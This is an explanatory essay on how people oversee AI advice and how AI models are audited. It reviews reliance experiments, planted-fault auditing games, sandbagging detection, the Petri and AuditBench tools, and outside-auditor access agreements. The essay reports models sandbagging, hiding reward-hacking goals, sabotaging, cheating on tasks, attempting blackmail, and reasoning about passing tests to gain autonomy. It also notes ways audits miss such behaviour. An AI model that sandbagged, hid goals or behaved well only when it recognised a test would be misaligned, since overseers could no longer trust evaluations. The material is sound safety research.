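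*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that separates the two effects more cleanly. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
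|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Plus explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Plus both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

More information made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Explanations significantly increased the share of correct decisions, but this was because most of the advice was correct. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and only about a third of those overrides were right. Random overrides would have been right a quarter of the time, so participants had some ability to spot errors, but not much. They were members of the public with little at stake, and professionals might do better.

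For a newer meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This isn't evidence that explanations help people catch more errors, because we would expect the same result if they simply made people follow a good adviser more often, as in the used-car experiment. The researchers also treat the finding as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

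Evidence that people can check for themselves looks more promising. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on a language model, while sources helped people reject its wrong answers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which showing people similar examples improved their overall performance, but highlighting the influential inputs didn't. A loan officer reviewing a refusal could likewise get more from the files of three similar past borrowers, including whether they repaid, than from a written justification.

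### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She pointed out that an explanation from a second method can't match the model perfectly, because then it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its user doesn't know which ones. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a scorecard, doesn't need a separate explanation.

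The loan model in the example could be a scorecard:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 60 |
| High income | +6 |
| Large debt | −8 |
| Missed payments | −10 |
| Large debt and missed payments together | −6 |
| Total | 42 |

If the officer learns that the missed payments belong to somebody else, she can cross out the last two deductions and get 58, which is an approval. With SHAP's −13, she would have got 55, which is the wrong score even though it gives the same decision here.

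For data like a loan file, where each column already has a clear meaning, Rudin disputes developers' common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is a three-rule model for predicting re-arrest, which was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use. She proposes that organisations should not deploy an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she proposes that they should have to report how accurate the interpretable options are. The second proposal seems hard to object to, since a bank can't know how much accuracy it would lose with a simpler model until somebody has built one.

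The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, similarly advises organisations to prioritise interpretable models for social and demographic data. But it accepts that opaque models are likely to be the most effective for classifying images, recognising speech or detecting anomalies in video. It also notes that regression models and decision trees become harder to interpret as the number of inputs grows. A scorecard with 400 lines, for example, would not be interpretable in practice.

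For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed or interviewed 59 people who build AI systems and found that they had little confidence in explanation tools, although only 19 completed the whole survey. The paper recommends interpretable models wherever people must be able to trace a decision.

Some partly interpretable image models first predict concepts that a person can name, then base their answer on those concepts. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people these concepts made them agree with the model more without making them more accurate. Their agreement tracked the model's performance only when they could also correct the concepts. So an interpretable model doesn't prevent over-reliance by itself, and being able to correct a wrong concept may matter more than seeing it.

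A scorecard cannot process an applicant's letter, but the bank could use a language model to extract the income and debts from it and then a scorecard to calculate the result. The officer can then compare the extracted figures with the letter, which is far easier than judging whether a language model's argument for refusal is sound.

### What the officer needs besides an explanation

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officer should override the recommendation only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the model is right 75% of the time, the odds that it is wrong start at 1 to 3, so she needs evidence more than three times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If the model is right 95% of the time, the evidence has to be more than 19 times as likely.

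An odd-looking explanation will rarely be that strong, but case information the model lacked can be, such as a letter from the credit agency confirming the mix-up over the missed payments or a signed contract for a better-paid job. The officer also has to know which facts the model received, or she may count the same evidence twice.

To apply this standard, she needs to know the model's error rate, preferably for the type of case she is reviewing. If the model is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time for self-employed applicants, the required strength of evidence for those applicants falls from 19 to about 2.3.

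Some evidence suggests such figures help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three different models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the two cues worked, and an error that all three models share could get a green light.

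Training probably isn't enough without such cues. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still did significantly worse than those who received correct ones.

Managers are most likely to overlook the officer's need for time. An officer with 60 applications in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If six of them need half an hour of phone calls, the other 54 get about five and a half minutes each. If the bank expects her to finish 100, she will have to stop making the calls and will mostly just agree with the system.

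Some designs deliberately slow people down, for example by having them record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. These designs can reduce over-reliance, but *Is That Clear?* notes that people tend to rate them less favourably. The bank therefore shouldn't choose between designs by asking officers which one they like.

The officer also needs real authority to override recommendations. If overriding one takes a written justification and a manager's signature while accepting it takes one click, she will accept some that she believes are wrong. The bank could ask for a short reason in both cases. It could also test her by planting wrong recommendations in closed files, as the shop did with bad refunds, so that no applicant is affected.

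Finally, officers need to find out how their past overrides turned out. Suppose an officer grants 50 loans that the model would have refused, and eight default. If the bank breaks even at a 10% default rate, her 16% rate looks too high, but with so few loans the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. Pooling the overrides of several officers would give a clearer answer.

When a loan officer refuses an applicant, whether by overriding the model's approval or by accepting its refusal, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. If her feedback comes only from defaults, she will see the bad loans she approved but not the good ones she refused, which will tend to make her too cautious. The bank can correct for this by lending to a small random sample of refused applicants just below the cut-off and recording how many repay.

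## Audit methods, tested on models with planted faults

Researchers can test the auditors of AI models by planting faults for them to find. In an auditing game, a red team of researchers trains a fault into a model, and a blue team looks for it without knowing what it is. The red team can then measure how often the blue team finds the fault, how long it takes, and how often it reports a fault in a model that has none.

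False accusations matter as much as missed faults. If few models have a hidden fault, even a modest false-alarm rate makes most accusations wrong, and the developer would soon ignore them. Scanners for rare bad transcripts have the same problem.

Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. That is encouraging, but with only four teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Repeating the game is difficult because people who have played it know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by researchers at Anthropic, adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

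### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do. Developers often choose a model's safeguards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could. The red team could prove this because a secret password restored their performance. The other three were sound, though two had harmless odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The blue team had three or four people and 160 person-hours, and then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging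 and each sound model at most 50%.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, no training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two after training. An auditor who cleared all five without examining them would have got three right. In its first report, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging. The team correctly flagged Oak, but this was partly luck, because its strongest suspicion concerned a set of reasoning tasks on which Oak wasn't sandbagging. The team's percentages are probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded extreme ones.

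Reading transcripts, by hand and with AI tools, worked poorly. Nobody found anything suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, while an analysis agent flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test as possibly calibrated to look neither weak nor strong. Yew was a copy of the auditors' trusted reference model, padded to look larger. The auditors expected more from a larger model, so they became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

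The auditors also tried many different prompts, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a sound one. But some sound models improved more than Cedar, even with prompts unrelated to the task.

Linear probes for deception gave the best evidence in the first phase, with clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tests. But harmless habits of speech also set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. The auditors couldn't establish that the probes were measuring deception, so they didn't trust the evidence against Cedar enough to use it.

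Training worked much better. The auditors fine-tuned a model on one correct worked example from a test, then measured how much its score on the whole test rose. Cedar improved so much that they reversed their verdict on it. They didn't have time to try this on Yew, or on the hacking exercises where Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points on those exercises, probably enough to reveal the sandbagging.

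Sound models can improve too, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, and so did the trusted reference model on some reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train a model on the kind of task being tested before measuring its capabilities. This seems sensible for tests with clear right answers. It is less useful for open-ended research, where nobody may be able to write the correct example. A model that underperformed in pursuit of some goal also might not respond to training as these two did.

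Before this game, the researchers had run an easier one with simpler faults and no distracting habits. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other, and accused none of the three sound models. The same methods produced three false alarms in the later game. An error rate from an auditing game therefore depends on both the method and the planted faults, and ten models are too few to measure it precisely.

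### Comparing tools across 56 models

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the same audit without remembering the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 faults, including flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each fault in two ways, by training models either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the fault, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

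This last step was necessary because many models admitted their faults. Before it, models trained on documents did so in response to about 51% of test prompts, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work. The stronger method reduced this to about 2%.

The auditing agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under test and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described the planted fault. Each figure below comes from 896 runs, 16 for each model tested.

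| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
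| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: an edit to the activations meant to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools didn't help when the agent had to decide how to use them, but they became the best three when a helper model wrote a varied batch of inputs, ran them all and returned the results. One planted fault was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely found it by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the helper ran user sampling, the model under test produced messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

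Interpretability tools helped mainly on models that were easier to audit. On models that had learned their fault from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For example, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. On models with the stronger training, interpretability tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

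Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by having a judge model decide whether a tool's output contained enough to identify the fault. Some tools that did well alone did little for the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three causes:

- The agent didn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs where it could use text completion, it never did.
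- Misleading output wasted its time. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them.
- It failed to draw the right conclusion. Some models had learned to write code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles.

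People can have the same trouble. The auditors who doubted their probes had a tool that pointed to Cedar, but they still recommended deploying the model. Developers of audit tools should therefore test whether the tools lead auditors to more correct verdicts, not just whether the output is useful. The size of the gap in AuditBench may be partly due to the small model that ran the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

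Text completion with a helper averaged 58% overall, but it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. The scoring is also generous, since a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. Because all 56 models have a planted fault, AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

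### How Petri runs an audit

Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, generates test conversations and scores them. The shop could use it to check whether its refund agent gives in to angry customers.

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short brief in ordinary language. It might ask for a customer who wants a refund on a kettle delivered 45 days ago and gets angrier after each refusal. It could also ask for a policy file with the 30-day rule and a tool for paying refunds.
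2. An auditor model reads the seed and sets the scene. It writes the target model's standing instructions and invents the tools.
3. The auditor plays the customer. If the target calls the refund tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no money moves. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model extracts the important passages from the transcript, writes a summary based on them, and scores the transcript on 36 standard dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The shop could add one for breaking the refund policy.
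5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed.

The results depend heavily on the seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that models were not very good at inventing audit strategies from scratch. The auditor can also spoil a test by leading the target. In tests of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, its messages sometimes included the question "Are there any authorities that should know?", so those runs tested whether the target would follow a hint.

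For a pilot study, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models from three companies took turns as auditor and judge, giving 25 combinations and 2,775 sets of scores per target. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A deception score of 0.1 doesn't mean a model deceives 10% of its users, since many seeds don't test for deception and others strongly encourage it.

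### Hit rates and false alarms of automated auditors

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. They mixed these with two sound models and ran Petri on all five, which produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 seeds. A researcher who plays the same role in real audits then had two hours to review the results.

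He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two sound models. Petri's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. The judge had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it was missing from the overall report and hard to see in the averages. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 1 for sabotage instead of 0, the average would rise by less than 0.01. The sound models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

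So the human reviewer was essential, and he succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An overseer who receives only average scores from an automated audit should ask for those transcripts too. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because the test included only two sound models. A method that wrongly flags half of all sound models would still raise no false alarms on these two a quarter of the time.

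Anthropic had earlier built three other auditing agents, with mixed results. One investigated the model from the game by Marks and colleagues and found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but something would still have to pick out the right answer. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success in this game. The researchers also developed the agent on this game, so its results may not carry over to others.

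Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that were only suspicious. A person had to read these, so the agent's real false-alarm rate depends on that person's judgement.

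### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A high hit rate on planted faults could be misleading, because the faults that matter most in practice are not planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal computation. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. Their results support this concern, since the same fault was much easier to find when a model learned it from documents instead of conversations. Learning a fault by accident could also affect how easy it is to find.

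Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that decided on its own to underperform might have to work out when and how, and might reveal this in its written reasoning. The red team in that study also knew roughly which methods the auditors would use, whereas nobody is trying to hide an accidental fault.

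The hit rate in an auditing game with planted faults is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for natural faults. The best available response is to plant the same fault in several ways, as AuditBench does, and give the most weight to the worst result. If a method finds 87% of faults in one group of models and about 31% in another, we have little reason to trust it on a model with an unknown history. Failures in easy games are informative, because if Petri's summary report misses models that sabotage openly, we can't rely on it to find models that try to hide their sabotage.

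Audits have also found natural faults. Anthropic's third agent brought out behaviour in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss". Such discoveries show that a method can work on natural faults, but its hit rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many it missed. When someone discovers a fault after release, the developer could give the old model to auditors who haven't heard about the fault and count how many find it. Over several years, this would produce a set of known natural faults for testing audit methods.

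### When the model recognises the audit

Every game described so far relies on the assumption that a model behaves in the audit as it would elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues recorded a case where this was doubtful. In a simulated conversation, an unauthorised employee ordered one of the saboteurs to release another AI model. The saboteur refused, but its reasoning beforehand included the question of whether this was a test and the point that refusing could earn it more autonomy for later sabotage. An auditor who scored only its actions would have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

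Simple arithmetic shows how much recognition can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share t of situations that it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share s of tests. The audit will then measure:

m = (1 − s) × t

If the model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of them overall, its true rate is 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%. If it misbehaves in none of 300 tests, only about 60 of them were informative, so by the rule of three the upper bound is about 5% instead of 1%. If it recognises every test, auditors learn nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. The formula is only a rough guide, because recognition is often partial, and a model may be most likely to recognise the extreme scenarios where misbehaviour would matter most.

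Anthropic expected Petri to slightly underestimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in extreme scenarios, because that model often recognised tests. The underestimate may be larger than Anthropic expected, since in the blackmail experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the same model attempted blackmail only after they suppressed its recognition of the test.

One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic has since added an option called Dish to Petri, which can run a test with the instructions and scaffold the model has in real use. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "realism win rate", which measures how easily Petri's transcripts can be told apart from real ones. Developers should publish such a measure next to the audit's results, because finding no problems is much weaker evidence when the tests look artificial.

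An auditor can also start from real conversations. Treutlein and colleagues took transcripts of actual coding work, removed one of the assistant's turns, and had the model under test write a new one. Everything before that turn is genuine, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. However, the method covers only situations that have already occurred, and one turn may be too short for a fault to show.

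Auditors can also use the model's written reasoning or activations to measure directly whether it recognises a test, and report results separately for the tests it appears to have recognised. None of these methods fully solves the problem. Treutlein and colleagues haven't yet tried their audit on saboteurs that behave well whenever they recognise a test, so the five correct verdicts apply only to models that don't hide their sabotage in this way. For models that do, an operator like the shop has to keep checking its agents' logs after deployment.

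### What audit tools exist, and what is missing

An auditor can now test a model's behaviour with a fairly complete set of free tools. Petri covers many behaviours, and Bloom, also from Anthropic, examines a chosen one in depth. Inspect runs tests, and Scout and Docent help people search the transcripts. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also maintains Inspect and Scout, so that Petri's results will seem more neutral. Petri now has more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to assess whether models would sabotage AI research.

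Tools for checking the auditors are newer. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and their agent, and Taylor and colleagues have released their sandbagging models. Vendors can therefore measure how often their audit tools find known faults. Buyers should ask for that figure and for the false-alarm rate on sound models with odd habits, which AuditBench doesn't provide.

Auditors have far fewer tools and records for examining anything outside the model, such as its training data. Verma and colleagues note that financial auditors have established tools and measures, but they find no standard way to assess the quality of AI training data. They also report that developers often treat documenting the data as optional and too slow. A tool for searching training data, such as the one that helped Anthropic's agent, can't help an auditor if nobody kept a usable record of the data.

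In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should cover a company's security, computing hardware and internal decisions as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet technically feasible and call for research to make them so.

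They also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, which would require software that continuously checks for such changes. Petri tests whatever model the auditor connects it to. If the company updates the model a week later, or gives customers a different version, the auditor's report will still describe the model that was tested.

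## What outside auditors need access to

In the sandbagging game, the auditors reversed their verdict on Cedar only after the organisers let them train the models. Outside auditors of a commercial model need the developer's permission to train it, or to do almost anything beyond sending messages and reading replies. Developers have good reasons to be careful, because a leak of the weights could be very damaging and the logs are full of customers' data. It therefore helps to know how much access an audit requires.

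### Matching access to the question

| Audit question | Access it requires | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give in to angry customers? | Inputs and outputs | Auditors have only the developer's word |
| What could it do for a skilled attacker? | A version without safeguards | Refusals and filters hide its abilities |
| Did it fail a test on purpose? | Raw reasoning and permission to fine-tune | Sandbagging looks like inability |
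| Did it recognise the test? | Raw reasoning and activations | Good behaviour may not carry over to real use |
| Did training reward deception? | Training data, graders, and copies of the model saved during training | Auditors may find a tendency but not its cause |
| Has it already misbehaved inside the company? | Internal logs, and a way to check that they are complete | Tests can't establish what happened |
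| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | Records of decisions, and interviews with staff | Nothing in the model reveals who approved its release |

An auditor who can only send messages to a model may well be able to prove that it can misbehave, since one bad transcript is enough, but will have much more trouble showing that it has no faults. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with only this black-box access have to look for dangerous inputs largely by trial and error, and often can't tell why a failure occurred. With white-box access, they can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful reply more likely. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information from outside the model, such as documentation and the developer's own test results.

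Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, make a similar case in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They point out that query limits can leave auditors of a public product with too little data. More access can also protect the developer, because auditors with enough time and context can rerun a surprising test and are less likely to overstate a danger.

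Even a small addition to black-box access can help a lot. Suppose a model answers "yes" to an improper refund request once in a thousand times. An auditor who collects 1,000 replies will see no "yes" about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the developer also supplies the probability of each possible next word, the auditor can see the 0.1% in a single query. This works only when the decision comes down to one word, so it would not give the probability that an agent reaches a refund after 50 steps.

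### Access levels and assurance levels

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make it more concrete:

| Level | Model access | Information | What it supports | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Basic assurance and finding some vulnerabilities | Minor updates and low-risk models |
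| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Targeted tests and better estimates of what the model can do | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Probably the most accurate risk assessment | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

The boundaries between access levels aren't settled. Charnock and colleagues include the chain of thought in some black-box access, while others count it as grey-box. A contract should therefore list the items the auditor will receive, not just name a level.

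Auditors also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues describe access periods ranging from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days, and note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, the blue team in the sandbagging game had four people who each spent about a week before its first report, which wasn't enough time.

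The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose measure how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. At the second, they receive more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and assess risks across the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

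High access doesn't guarantee high assurance. An auditor with AL3 access to one model may have to rely on the developer's claim that customers get the same model. An auditor with every weight and activation can't tell from them whether managers ignored a warning before release.

### What developers have granted

OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning text, all through an online interface. METR also received a set-up guide and written answers to a questionnaire about risks.

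That was enough to reveal a problem with METR's main measurement, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts. METR reported all three estimates and called none of them robust. A tester who had received only pass-or-fail scores might have missed the cheating and published the highest estimate.

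METR also said that if later models showed fewer bad tendencies, this access could not establish whether training had made them better behaved or better at evading the monitors. METR considers it impossible to tell the two apart in a traditional evaluation before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than it had in earlier work. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very robust. Testing a public chatbot could not support this conclusion, because it depends on what the companies let their own agents do.

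From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site, and the laptops it lent them never left the premises.

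Anthropic went further in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues.

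Anthropic places outside evaluators in three tiers, and only METR is on the highest so far. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The terms of publication differ at least as much as the access:

| Assessment in 2026 | What assessors could use | Terms of publication |
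|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, raw reasoning and written answers | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, without disclosing redactions |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Transcripts, message-board data and interviews | OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but the investigators could say whether it mattered |
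| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what risk-assessment staff can use | No approval needed; METR may describe and dispute the few permitted kinds of redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions | OpenAI may redact evidence, but Apollo may explain the effect |

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different task (announcement reposted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

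METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and the monitors' records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have not yet agreed the scope of a separate assessment of the monitors.

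Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. Both sides intend to continue with a second review of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study the model's internals during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. The work is useful, but this makes it closer to consulting than to an audit.

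Apollo Research has the most ambitious task. A team of six will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It will test four claims, each of which requires different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | How Apollo could miss a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, code and records of changes | OpenAI withholds a relevant data set |
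| Strong tests do not provoke it | Models, tools and computing power | The model recognises the tests |
| No model has attempted it during internal use | Internal logs | The logs are incomplete, or cover the wrong period |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Raw reasoning and the monitors | A model acts without writing down its reasons |

The third claim will be especially hard to confirm because it requires showing that something never happened. OpenAI's announcement lists Apollo's access only for the first stage of the work, and the list includes behaviours the monitors flagged. Apollo would also need a random sample of runs that nobody flagged. Without that sample, it could confirm only that the monitors had found no subversion.

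Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), an Argentine news report, describes further limits on Apollo's access. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because it is technically difficult to share. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, but Apollo can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping it without seeing what was withheld. It would help if OpenAI listed every withheld item and the reason for each, so that its oversight committee could inspect a random sample.

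OpenAI also decides which employees may speak to assessors, though assessors can ask for others. The conversations are off the record. If Apollo learns something important from an employee, it must establish the information independently or ask OpenAI to attest to it formally before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

This protects employees from having their remarks quoted and prevents OpenAI from suppressing a claim without leaving a trace. But it helps only if employees are willing to speak. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious. All three consider the new agreements a retreat from Altman's commitment.

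They seem to be right. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and the four projects are short. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though OpenAI says it is exploring such assessments for the future. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that a footnote to the announcement acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Still, Apollo and METR will be able to examine training data and records that outsiders could not get from any public product.

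### Who pays, sets the scope and redacts

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Such dependence is hard to avoid. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments but accepts free use of their models, and an assessor who works in a developer's office on the developer's laptop depends heavily on that developer.

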